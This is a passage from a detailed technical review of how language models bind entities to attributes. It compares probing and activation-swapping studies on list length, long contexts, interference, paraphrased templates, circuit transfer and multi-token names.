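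Feng and colleagues' binding method allows a comparison only on the entity index. Both methods used the vector at "female" in Tulu-2-13b to identify whether a nurse or a CEO in a text was female. When the pairings went against the stereotype, the grid method was right 94% of the time, Feng and colleagues' method about 83%, and asking the model directly about 56%. Dai and colleagues estimated the last two figures from a published bar chart. In their printed example, however, the second person listed has the second gender listed, so a simple order index would also give the right answer.

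### Moving between domains

A probe trained on one domain often did poorly on another, so the five domains don't share a single grid in the same directions. The researchers suggest instead that the grids are shifted versions of one another. To apply a probe from domain A to a vector from domain B, they first add a translation vector:

Δ(cell) = average vector for that cell in A − average vector for the same cell in B

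R² improved considerably with the translation, but the improvement is hard to interpret because the formula has a separate translation for each of the twelve cells. Adding Δ(cell) to the vectors from domain B moves their average for that cell exactly onto the average from domain A, where the probe already works. The probe would therefore work on the averages even if the two domains had nothing in common.

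An invented example with the four relations of one entity illustrates this:

| Right index | Probe's output in new domain | After one shift for all cells | After a separate shift for each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The probe puts the relations in the wrong order, and a single shift can't fix that. A separate shift for each cell can correct any error, but to choose the right shift you have to know the cell, which is what the probe is supposed to predict.

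Some of the researchers' own checks suggest the same problem. For certain pairs of domains, the probe did better with only the translation vector than with the real vector from the other domain. The researchers acknowledge that the translation may contain information about the indices, but they consider this only part of the explanation because the translation alone did worse for other pairs, such as objects to cities. Random vectors and a learned matrix also did worse than the translation, but a random vector contains no information about the cell.

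A single translation for each pair of domains would be much better evidence of a common code, especially if it were estimated from some cells and worked on the others. The researchers' theoretical explanation assumes such a translation, which removes the effect of the domain and leaves the index unchanged. The current evidence supports a similar mechanism in each domain, since steering works in all five with a projection learned for each, but not a common code that a researcher could learn once and then read in any text. The lookback study likewise found that the pointer to an answer occupied a different subspace when the stories changed.

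The test on real documents has the same limitation. It used Re-DocRED, a dataset of documents annotated with the relations between entities. The researchers numbered the relations in order of introduction, trained a probe on one part of the dataset and tested it on another. The probe did better on documents that resembled the training documents. An order index could explain this, but so could a probe that detects the meaning of each relation, because similar documents tend to introduce the same relations in the same order. Biographies, for example, often begin with a birth date and then a nationality. The researchers claim only that the signal can appear in real text when the contexts are similar, and they did not intervene on the model in this test.

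### When one word is no longer enough

The three-role tasks of Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't require a model to combine the two words in the question. All the words in their binding matrix are distinct, so if the question is what music Mary played on the guitar, only one clause mentions Mary and only one mentions the guitar. Either word alone identifies the clause, so a model could ignore the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from how they construct the texts.

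Three short clauses are enough to make both words necessary:

| Clause | Who | What | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | tea | Rome |
| 2 | Ann | ale | Oslo |
| 3 | Tim | tea | Oslo |

Where did Ann order tea? "Ann" on its own leaves Rome and Oslo, and so does "tea". Only the two together give Rome.

Storing every pair of words that occur together wouldn't be enough either. The clauses pair Ann with tea, Ann with Oslo, and tea with Oslo, although Ann never ordered tea in Oslo. If the text added that she did, the set of pairs would stay the same, so a model that stored only the pairs could not tell the two texts apart.

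A label for each clause, whether a tag or an order index, would store the information correctly. The difficulty comes when the model reads the question, because "Ann" leads to labels 1 and 2, "tea" leads to labels 1 and 3, and the model has to find the label they share.

The grid account has a different problem. If Ann is an entity and the place of an order is a relation, the same cell has to contain both Rome and Oslo. No cell has two attributes in the texts of Dai and colleagues. Treating each order as an entity, with a person, a drink and a place as its attributes, would leave one attribute in each cell. But the question doesn't name the order, so the model would still need both the person and the drink to find it.

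The three-mechanism formula would also need to change, because its lexical term points to a single place. One natural extension gives a clause a boost for each queried word it contains. With an invented boost of 2.5 per word and no other terms, clause 1 scores 5 and the other two score 2.5 each. A softmax then gives clause 1 a probability of 86%, so adding the boosts is enough to favor it strongly in this example.

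Addition becomes unreliable when many clauses match one of the two words:

| Twenty other clauses | Probability of the right clause |
|---|---|
| share no word with the question | 88% |
| each share one word with the question | 38% |

A model that responded only when both words matched would not show this drop. Adding partial matches without lengthening the list could therefore distinguish the two ways of combining words. Texts with distinct words have no partial matches, so both ways give similar results.

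### The closest existing evidence

The belief stories of Prakash and colleagues come closest to requiring a model to use both the character and the object. If Bob filled the bottle and Carla filled the cup without Bob knowing, the right answer to what Bob believes is in the cup is "unknown". Looking up only "Bob" would give the drink in the bottle, and looking up only "cup" would give Carla's drink.

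The model therefore has to check whether the two words belong together. If they do, either word is enough to find the drink, because each story gives its characters different containers with different contents. The stories test whether a model can detect a mismatch, but not whether it can choose between several clauses that each match in part. The hypothesised pointer does contain the order indices of both the character and the container, as the tea example requires.

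Psychologists have used texts with repeated words for decades, though usually with two roles. A typical experiment presents participants with a list of people and places in which some people appear in several places. Participants take longer to recognise a pair when its person or place also occurs in other pairs. This is called the fan effect, and a word's fan is the number of facts in which it occurs.

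Some language models show a similar effect. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, gave models lists of this kind and measured the probabilities of the words "present" and "absent". Some models became less certain as the fan increased, most clearly Mistral and SOLAR. In these two models, as in people, the size of the effect also depended on the repeated word's role.

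*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect on accuracy, mainly for GPT-4. With 32 facts about people and locations, the model's accuracy at recognising them fell from 0.991 to 0.915 as the fan increased, so repeated words do make the task harder.

These experiments measure only behaviour. Recognising a pair is also easier than finding a missing third word, because the recognition question already contains the whole fact. No study seems to have repeated the swaps at the last token on three-role texts with shared words.

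## More entities and longer contexts

The tag experiments used two or three pairs, and the order-index experiments used seven. Researchers disagree about whether models still use the mechanisms found in these experiments for retrieval when the list has twenty pairs or the context runs to thousands of tokens.

A longer list makes the task harder by giving the model more groups to tell apart and by putting more tokens between most facts and the question. Most experiments change both at once.

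### From three groups to twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their swap at the last token for every list length from three to twenty groups, using Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b on the box and music tasks. At every length, the positional mechanism was strong for the first and last groups. For the groups in between, it weakened as the list grew. In the middle of a list of twenty, the models chose the group at the copied position about 20% of the time. Random choice would give 5%, so the copied position still had an effect, but it usually didn't determine the answer.

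The researchers drew up confusion matrices to see where the other answers went. Each row stands for a position copied into the run, and each column for the group the model answered from. A precise mechanism would fill only the diagonal, but in the middle rows the answers spread to neighbouring groups. For example, if the tenth position was copied, the model was more likely to answer from the ninth or eleventh group than from the fifth. The matrices leave out answers that the lexical or reflexive mechanism predicted, so they show how the positional mechanism behaves when neither of the other two determines the answer, not how often the model makes mistakes.

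The blur also appears in the vectors. The researchers trained probes to predict a group's place from the vectors at its own tokens and at the last token, in lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The first and last groups were easy to separate, while the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list. This fits what Dai and colleagues saw with seven pairs, where each place covered a range of values along a single direction. Twenty such ranges would be crowded unless the total span along that direction grew with the list.

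Overall probe accuracy can exaggerate this trend, because longer lists contain a larger share of middle groups. Suppose a probe always identified the two end groups and got 60% of the others right, whatever the list's length. Its overall accuracy would be 76% for five groups and 64% for twenty, even though no place had become harder to read. The growing overlap among the middle groups is therefore better evidence than overall accuracy.

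With twenty groups, the near misses clustered around the copied place in all nine models, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. But the researchers varied the length of the list only in the 2-billion and 7-billion models. Position was stronger in the larger Qwen models, so it may stay reliable for longer lists in a 72-billion model, though the researchers didn't test where it would start to fail.

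### Groups or tokens

To separate the effect of the number of groups from that of text length, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler until each was as long as a list of twenty. Results for the padded lists were much the same as for the unpadded ones, and did not resemble those for the list of twenty. The number of groups therefore matters more than the number of tokens, at least at this small scale. At about seven tokens per clause, twenty box clauses come to roughly 140 tokens.

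A second experiment used much longer texts, of up to about 10,000 tokens. The researchers wrote 1,000 filler sentences that contain nothing to track, such as "this logic is easy to follow", and put up to 500 tokens of them between consecutive groups. The reported results cover Gemma-2-2b on the box task.

The mix of mechanisms hardly changed at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence, while the positional share and the share of mixed answers rose slightly. The mixed answers still centred on the copied position but spread more widely around it. At 10,000 tokens, information about position had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but it remained stronger for the second half.

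The positional share could rise while early places faded because it is an average over the whole list and measures position relative to competing mechanisms. A weaker lexical mechanism can raise the share even if the positional signal has not improved anywhere.

Gemma's design may explain some of the fading. According to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, half of the layers attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens and the other half to the latest 8,192. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the last token can't attend directly to the first half of the list in the short-range layers, or to the earliest groups in any layer. A model with a longer attention range could behave differently on the same text.

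A model may also still have access to a pair after the signal for it fades late in the text. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes a test with two entities, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. Probes read the right entity's colours slightly better than the other entity's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. This advantage fell to roughly zero within about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that the model reads the binding again from its source when a question needs it, as in a lookback.

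Bogdan and Lindsey found a similar limit on what later tokens carry. They gave Qwen3-32B four-sentence descriptions of eight characters and trained probes to read every character's trait from the full stops. The current character's trait was almost perfectly readable, and the previous one's was also clear. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first, whose trait remained readable deep into the text. Later tokens therefore don't carry the full list, and the model has to retrieve most of it from the original descriptions. They found that it did this for factual questions, even when the previous character's trait was also available at a later token.

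### Accurate answers from a changed mechanism

The 20% figure measures one signal's effect after a swap, not the model's accuracy. Without a swap, Gemma-2-2b answered 98% of the box questions correctly. An imprecise positional signal does little harm as long as the lexical and reflexive mechanisms work.

Wrong answers are just as hard to trace back to a mechanism. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with a simple formula for recall, the share of questions a model answers correctly:

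p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

Here b is the chance of guessing right, s is the probability that the model has kept the pair, and a is the probability that it finds a pair it has kept. In the main test, b is 0.04, so a recall of 0.52 means s · a is 0.5. The model may have lost half the pairs and found all the rest, or kept every pair and found only half of them. Counting correct answers can't distinguish these cases.

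### How many bindings a model can hold

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how recall falls as the list grows. Their threshold is the smallest number of pairs at which recall drops below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy with a single pair. A model with a threshold of 16 therefore already gets about half of the questions wrong at 16 pairs.

Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the threshold ranged from 3 to 24, which was the most the test could measure. Size was a poor guide in one family and a better one in another:

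| Family | Parameters (billions) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.41, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 3, 10, 24 or more, 16 |

The median was 3 for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. In a separate measurement on models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the 0.82 power of size, so doubling the size multiplied capacity by about 1.8. The fit uses only 11 models from four families. After controlling for size, the newer training methods made no detectable difference in this measurement, but only three of the 11 models were trained with them.

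With eight pairs, adding 256 tokens of filler after the list reduced median recall across eight models from 0.54 to 0.20. Filler also reduced recall when there was only one pair, so part of the drop was unrelated to telling pairs apart. The median model kept about 54% of its capacity relative to its single-pair accuracy without filler, and 96% relative to its single-pair accuracy with filler. These results are compatible with filler making any pair harder to retrieve while leaving the effect of additional pairs much the same.

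These capacity figures do not establish general limits on binding. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that adding pairs also lengthened the text, and they tested none of the largest current models. Gemma's 98% on box questions also shows how much a count can depend on the model and the task's wording.

### Interference between bindings

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested much larger models on text that repeatedly updates the values of up to 46 keys. A text might give "visual art: Braque", then a value for "tools", then "visual art: Pollock". At the end, the model has to name the latest value for each key. The older values disrupt recall of the latest ones, an effect psychologists call proactive interference.

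As the number of updates per key rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount with each doubling. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the right one. As updates increased, the wrong answers came from further back, and eventually the models gave values that had never appeared. Because the kind of error can change with the number of updates, results from moderately long lists may not carry over to very long ones.

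Wang and Sun also kept the text the same length and changed how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right with two keys and less than 5% with all 46. They treat this drop as interference that doesn't depend on length. But a model that reports 46 values also has to write a much longer answer, and each value it writes adds to the text it must search. Asking about one key at a time would have been a cleaner test.

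Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better, while the length of the context window made no significant difference. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports the same result for context length but not for size. Parameter count explained 49% of the variation in resistance to interference when newer information disrupted older information, but only 6% when older information disrupted newer information, which is the case Wang and Sun studied. In that case, accuracy at 200 or more updates was usually either above 85% or below 5%, so a smooth average decline could hide sudden failures in individual runs.

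Near misses may have a cause other than imprecise position information. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) compared two explanations in 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The task was N-back, in which a model reads a stream of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Models often accepted a letter that had appeared one place before or after the target position. At N = 2, they accepted a median of 79% of these near misses, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

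Models may make errors because their attention is too blurred to single out the right item, or because the content of other letters leaks into the decision even when attention finds that item. When models missed a true match at N = 2, the relevant attention heads were focused on the wrong place only 16% of the time. Two interventions were compared by their effect on sensitivity, which is the distance between the model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread. Sharpening those heads' attention raised sensitivity by a median of at most 0.05, while halving the letter information stored at all the other items raised it by 0.60. This supports leakage as the main cause.

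Accepted lures are less clear-cut, because attention was on the wrong item in more than 90% of them. Gong explains that the heads search for the letter, which on those trials is at the lure. A probe could still distinguish most accepted lures from true matches, so the model had computed the position but made little use of it.

N-back involves no pairs, so the result doesn't refute Gur-Arieh and colleagues' account. Their evidence also goes beyond near misses, since they copied a place into the model and saw its answers cluster around that place. Using probes, they also found overlapping places in long lists, whereas Gong found clearly separated ones a few letters back. But the comparison suggests an experiment on box lists in which researchers would weaken the content of the neighbouring groups without changing any information about place. If the near misses disappeared, blur alone could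 not explain them.

### Missed facts in the middle of long texts

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that language models use facts at the beginning and end of a long text better than facts in the middle, an effect now called "lost in the middle". Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the results of their padding experiment may explain it. As the text grows, the lexical mechanism weakens and the positional one becomes noisier, so the model has no precise way to find a fact in the middle.

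The suggestion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. It measured which mechanism determined the answer after a swap, not how often the undisturbed model was wrong at each place in the list. The pattern also doesn't quite match the effect to be explained, which is a dip in the middle. At 10,000 tokens, the influence of place weakened across most of the first half of the list.

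The longest padded texts may instead show what happens near the limit of a model's context window. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the dip in the middle occurs consistently in texts that fill up to about half the window. In longer texts, models do better the closer a fact is to the end. Gemma's padded texts exceeded its 8,192-token window, so given this finding, you would expect a bias towards later groups.

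As *The Position Curse* (2026) points out, tests of the middle effect ask for a fact by its content, not its position. A working lexical mechanism could find the fact without using its position, so the weakening of that mechanism is probably the more important half of the explanation. The paper's own tests ask for items by position, and it reports that models struggle with the last few items in a list. A sharp internal signal for the last group evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can use it to answer a question about position.

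Other explanations place the cause before retrieval. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that an untrained transformer already gives more weight to the beginning and end of its input. In a simplified model, each token takes the average of itself and everything before it at each layer. With twenty tokens and two layers, the first token contributes 18% to the last one's vector and the tenth about 4%. Early tokens contribute more because they enter more of the averages. Residual connections, which carry each token's own vector forward, then give the final token extra weight. Only the final token gets this extra weight, though, and a fact near the end of a text usually comes some way before it.

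*Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the U-shaped pattern to training. Training on tasks that require long-distance recall produced an advantage for early items, training on tasks weighted towards recent items produced an advantage for late items, and training on both produced the U-shape. Neither this nor the architectural explanation rules out the binding explanation, because an untrained bias or the demands of training could be what blurs the middle positions.

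The effect isn't universal either. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested instructions at five positions in a file and detected no U-shape, though the study was too small to rule out a weak one.

To confirm the explanation, researchers would need to measure accuracy and mechanism on the same texts, well within the model's context window. Accuracy should fall where the lexical signal has weakened and the positional signal has blurred. The wrong answers should come mainly from neighbouring groups, which was not the case in Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests. Copying a strong lexical signal from a short text into the long one should then restore the right answer. A text with a single pair surrounded by filler would be a useful control. It has no neighbouring groups to confuse with the right one, so if the model still missed the pair more often when it was in the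 middle of the text, confusion between groups could not be the whole cause.

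## Varied phrasing in place of one sentence frame

A list of twenty groups with filler between them still repeats one sentence frame, just as a list of three does. The repetition creates regularities that a model can use instead of working out which items belong together.

In the plain box text, every object comes the same number of tokens before its box, so a model could find the coffee by going to "Z" and stepping back a fixed distance. Each clause contains exactly one group, so a label for "second clause" would work as well as a label for the stone and Box M. The object always comes before its box, so matching the first object with the first box always gives the right answer.

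The researcher's method can pick up the same regularities. A mean intervention, for example, keeps any difference between the first and second clauses that is present in every text, whether or not it relates to binding.

### Six ways to reword a box text

The original here is "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M."

| Variation | Rewritten text | Where to expect trouble |
|---|---|---|
| New verbs | The coffee ended up in Box Z, the stone sits in Box M. | Only if the model copies repeated phrases |
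| Changed order of roles | Box Z holds the coffee, the stone is in Box M. | Three-mechanism view: asking what a box contains allows a lexical lookup in the first clause but not in the second |
| All boxes first | Boxes Z and M hold the coffee and the stone respectively. | Any view on which the label marks a clause |
| Later mentions | The coffee and the stone are in different boxes. The latter is in Box M, the former in Box Z. | Order-index view: the first object belongs to the second box |
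| Free narrative | Mara hid the coffee in Box Z. She wanted the stone too, but it was still in Box M. | Methods that need aligned tokens |
| Another language | El café está en la caja Z, la piedra está en la caja M. | Lexical mechanism, if the question asks for "coffee" in English |

Under the tag view, a model should handle every row as long as it understands the sentence, because a tag records only which words belong together. Most paraphrases therefore can't refute this view. The row with later mentions is the most useful for distinguishing tags from order, because a model that matched the first object with the first box would get both boxes wrong.

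### New verbs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 12 wordings of a clause for their box task and another 12 for their music task. They picked a wording at random for each group, so a single list mixed several wordings. They then repeated the swap at the last token in Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b and found the same pattern as before.

The phrasing varies less than the number 12 suggests. In the three quoted box wordings, the object is "stored in", "left in" or "ended up in" its box. All three name the object first, with the same number of words between it and the box's letter. Each group also gets one wording, so a clause still contains one group. The other wordings probably keep the same order of roles, because if some had named the box first, the same question would have needed a lexical lookup in some clauses and a reflexive one in others, making the contrast between answer positions less clear.

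Their ten tasks differ more than the wordings do. In one, the groups are entries in a Python dictionary, such as `b={'name':'John', 'Country':'US'}`, and the pattern appears there too. But each text uses one frame throughout.

The mixture of mechanisms probably held across the 12 wordings because none of the three mechanisms uses the verb, rather than because the mixture is general. The test does count against one rival, a model that answers by continuing a string it has seen before, since the question no longer repeats the wording of most clauses. A model that relies on one group per clause, or on a fixed order of roles, would still have passed.

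### Changing where the names and attributes stand

Two of the tasks in Feng and Steinhardt change the sentence structure. One lists both names before both countries. In the other, the context is, for example, that the square is green and the question is which shape is green, so the answer comes before the queried word.

Both were part of the test that erases the binding in the capitals task and tries to restore it with difference vectors from another task. With three pairs, the results were:

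| Source of the added vectors | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|
| Capitals task itself | 0.88 |
| All names before all countries | 0.87 |
| People and foods | 0.80 |
| Shape before colour | 0.71 |
| People and one-sentence biographies | 0.47 |
| Random directions | 0.31 |

Guessing would score 0.33. Listing the names first barely lowers the score, which is good evidence that the vectors don't just mark words in the same clause. Reversing the roles lowers it more, but the shapes task also changes the kind of words involved. The score falls by 0.08 on the foods task even though the order stays the same, so the reversal probably explains only part of the drop on the shapes task.

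None of this separates tags from order, because the first entity goes with the first attribute in every one of these tasks.

### Stories and translations

Feng and colleagues tried free narrative and a second language. They built what they call propositional probes, which read whole facts, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy), from the vectors of Tulu-2-13b. They drew 512 sets of six random facts about two people and produced three versions of each set:

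1. A template of six short sentences that alternates between the two people ("Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan.").
2. A one-paragraph story that GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote from the template.
3. A Spanish translation of the story by the same model.

The researchers computed a direction for each of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. They averaged the layer-20 vectors that represent the word in the template texts, then subtracted the average for all words of that kind. In the first step, a probe selects for each token the word whose direction has the highest dot product with the token's vector, or no word if that product is below a threshold.

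The second step gives each attribute to the most similar name in the binding subspace from the two-pair texts.

They scored the output in two ways. Exact match is the share of texts in which all six facts are right. The Jaccard index divides the number of facts in both the true and predicted sets by the number in either. If the probes assign one of the six facts to the wrong person, the sets share five of seven distinct facts, which gives 0.71.

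| | Template | Story | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, exact match | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Probes, Jaccard | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asking the model, exact match | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Asking the model, Jaccard | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Probes with a random subspace, Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The last row is about what guessing each attribute by coin toss would give, since getting three of six right results in three shared facts out of nine.

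Much of the fall in exact match from 0.97 to 0.26 comes from the first step, identifying the words, rather than from binding. The food probe found the right foods in 85% of the stories but only 58% of the translations. If the four word probes made their errors independently, they would get every word right in about 68% of the stories and 35% of the translations. Among those texts, the pairing would then be perfect in about 81% of the stories and 75% of the translations. The errors probably tend to occur in the same difficult texts, which would make these pairing rates lower, but they could hardly fall below 65% and 45%. Choosing the pairings by six coin tosses would get them all right in less than 2% of texts.

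A binding subspace found with a two-sentence template still works fairly well in a Spanish story. This is the best evidence so far that binding information has a similar form across phrasings. The researchers set the word probes' thresholds on rewritten and translated validation texts, so the probes did not come from templates alone. However, those thresholds affect only which words the probes find, not how the words are paired.

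The stories also do little to test the order-index view. The printed example describes Carol for several sentences, calling her "she", whereas the template alternates between the two people, so the pairing can't depend on alternation. But the story opens with Carol and Italy, as the template does. If most of the stories keep that order, the first name still goes with the first country.

The researchers also did not edit the model's state while it read a story, so these scores show that the binding is present but not that the model uses it. In another test, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before each story. The model's exact match on questions dropped from 0.93 to 0.04 while the probes' score stayed at 0.55, so the bindings were still readable when the model's answers did not agree with them.

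### When the first name goes with the second country

Feng and colleagues then used the probes on texts that change one regularity at a time. To break the constant spacing, they inserted phrases such as "a dedicated advocate who cultivates rare plants" between a name and its country. The probes did as well as before. To change the order, they wrote texts of five kinds:

| Order | Example | Probes |
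|---|---|---|
| Name, country, name, country | Ann lives in Peru. Omar lives in Japan. | do well |
| Names, then countries | Ann and Omar live in Peru and Japan respectively. | do well |
| Second clause reversed | Ann lives in Peru. Japan is where Omar lives. | do well |
| Later mentions, same order | Ann and Omar are friends. The former lives in Peru. The latter lives in Japan. | do well |
| Later mentions, crossed order | Ann and Omar are friends. The latter lives in Japan. The former lives in Peru. | 44% exact match |

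In the first four kinds, the first name goes with the first country. Only the last kind separates order from meaning, much as the phrase "but not in that order" would. On that kind, probes that paired names with countries by order alone would score 0%, those that paired them at random would score 25%, and those that paired them by meaning would score 100%.

The probes got 56% of texts wrong. In 78% of those, they assigned both countries to the same person, so in about 44% of all texts they got one country right and one wrong. They swapped the two countries in only about 12% of all texts. Overall, they assigned 66% of countries to the right person. When the researchers required each person to have a different country, exact match rose to 76%.

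Feng and colleagues conclude that the subspace contains both order and the actual binding, and the results support this. The right pairing is more than three times as common as the swapped one, which a pure order index can't explain. The probes also do much worse here than on the other four kinds, and an arbitrary tag unrelated to order can't easily explain that.

It is less clear whether the model or the method mixes order with binding. The researchers found the subspace using templates in which order and binding coincide, so it may include directions that encode order but that the model doesn't use for binding. They argue that the model confuses the two, and cite another text: "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France." The model did badly on questions about this text, but mainly because it tended to give "Alice" as both the first and the second name. That error is in listing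 the people, a step that comes before saying who lives where.

Some of their similarity plots show a clearer pattern than the 44% result. When a text had already said where both people live, "the former" and "the latter" had the same binding vectors as the people they refer to, in either order. The pattern may be clearer because those people already had attributes when they were mentioned again. But the plots cover only single examples, and no edit tested whether the model relies on the similarity.

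### A format with a different mechanism

Feng and Steinhardt found a different mechanism, which they call direct binding, in a multiple-choice format. The text lists two labelled options, then gives a film review, and the model has to answer with the label of the option that fits the review. LLaMA-30b could not do the task when the options came before the review, so they used Tulu-13b, a related model trained to follow instructions.

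They copied vectors between two texts that differ only in which letter goes with which option:

| | Original text | Text copied from |
|---|---|---|
| First line | C: Negative | A: Negative |
| Second line | A: Positive | C: Positive |

Copying the vectors of just the last two tokens of each line, the end of the option word and the space after it, was enough to switch the answers almost completely. Those tokens are identical in the two texts, and "Negative" is the first option in both. If its vector contained only the word and a tag, copying it wouldn't change the answers. The model must therefore have added something to these tokens' vectors from the letter at the start of the line.

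Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the model stores the label with the option, the simpler account that their own experiments ruled out for the capitals task. But a pointer to the label would produce the same result, since both letters occur in both texts. Copying from a text with the labels B and D would distinguish the two explanations. A stored letter would make the model answer "B" or "D", while a pointer would have nothing to point to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later used a similar test for the reflexive mechanism.

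The order of roles can't fully explain the different mechanism, because in the shapes task the answer also comes before the queried word, and editing the tags worked there. The multiple-choice experiment differs in several other ways, including the model, the line-by-line layout and the use of bare letters, and it doesn't isolate which of them matters.

A researcher who started with multiple-choice questions could have reported, with equally clean results, that models store the answer with the word and need no tags. High scores within one format show that the mechanism exists in that format, but they provide very little evidence about how many other mechanisms the model has.

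### Whether circuits survive a new template

The same question comes up for circuits in general, and recent evidence is divided. The strongest negative result comes from Wu, Tonin and Cevher's *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). They compared circuits across templates in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, in which "The book on the table" takes a singular verb and "The books on the table" takes a plural one.

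They measured faithfulness by dividing the change in the circuit's output between two such sentences by the change in the full model's output. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences, at a size where faithfulness was on average within 0.2 of a perfect 1. They then measured how many connections the circuits shared.

For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues also report that circuits depended on the template in two other tasks. They argue that because templates are unlimited, it may be impossible to find one circuit that explains a whole task.

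The two groups suggest that, at least for agreement, the model doesn't need a new circuit for each wording, since several templates used much the same one. Two circuits with different connections could also carry out the same steps, and counting shared connections would not reveal this.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports much better generalisation for subject-verb agreement. It tests whether one circuit is enough on other texts, instead of finding a new circuit for each sentence. The circuit scored between 81% and 88% on most altered versions of the original template, compared with 83% on the original. The exception was the version with an adverb before the verb. The circuit also worked on naturalistic sentences and on held-out subjects and verbs. Activations from one template usually worked in another, but those from the simplest template did not transfer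 to the rest.

These two findings are compatible. A model may have more than one set of connections that can do a task, so a circuit found with one template could be sufficient on a second template even if a new search on the second would produce a different circuit.

Mild rewording seems to matter little. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the circuits that models use to rate texts before and after a change in the instruction's wording. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B's circuits before and after the change shared 74.9% of their connections, compared with 65–70% for circuits from two halves of the same data and less than 5% for random circuits. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports less overlap but a common core. In a task about who receives something, the circuits for one sentence and its paraphrases were limited to 500 connections each, and 66 connections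 appeared in all of them.

Researchers could run both kinds of test on the LLaMA-7B box circuit by keeping its 72 heads and measuring accuracy on each rewritten box text, then searching for a circuit from scratch and comparing the heads. The low score in the earlier experiment that added a clause before the list suggests that the circuit's positional signal may fail under some changes to the text.

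Text written by people would be harder still. The closest tests of binding on such text either probe documents without changing the model's state or measure only behaviour. Dai and colleagues did the first with their grid, and *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) does the second with naturalistic narratives. No study seems to have swapped binding information inside a model as it processed prose that was not generated from a list of facts.

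## Multi-token names and unfamiliar words

Rewording a text changes its verbs and sentence structure but usually keeps its names and nouns, which in binding studies are mostly short, common words. Ordinary text also contains rare surnames, drug names and newly made-up words. When a name is long enough to span several tokens, the researcher has to decide which of them to examine. The model may also have trouble with an unfamiliar name because it has learned little or nothing about it. Many unusual words are both long and unfamiliar, so the two problems are hard to tell apart.

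### Choosing which token to replace

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build by merging the character sequences that most often occur side by side in a large body of text. A common name like "Ann" therefore tends to become one token. A rarer one like "Siobhan" might become "Si", "ob" and "han", though the split differs between models.

The vector at "Si" can't represent the whole name, because it would be the same if the name turned out to be something else that begins with "Si". In "Ann lives in Peru", a researcher who wants to replace the name's state has one obvious token to start with. In "Siobhan lives in Peru" there are several options:

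| Tokens replaced | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| "Si" | The model has not yet read the name |
| "han" | Later tokens can still draw on "Si" and "ob" from the old name |
| "han" and "lives" | Covers a tag that has moved on to the next word, but still leaves "Si" and "ob" |
| All three pieces and "lives" | Requires a second name with three pieces |

If a swap fails, either the model has no tag or the researcher did not move all of it. Even with one-token names, Feng and Steinhardt had to replace the following token as well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that some information about the queried word reached the end of the text through the token after that word.

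In models with rotary embeddings, researchers may be able to avoid the need for equal lengths by changing a state's apparent position, as Feng and Steinhardt did to test position independence. In principle, the three tokens of "Siobhan" could then replace "Ann" without moving the rest of the list.

### How a model joins the pieces

Research on detokenization, the process by which a model joins pieces into a word, suggests that the last piece usually carries the representation of the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the full word can usually be decoded from the last piece's vector after three to five layers, though some words take up to 15. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, the last token of a long word or a name like "Neil Young" loses information about individual tokens in the early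 layers. This would be expected if the model had replaced the pieces with a single unit.

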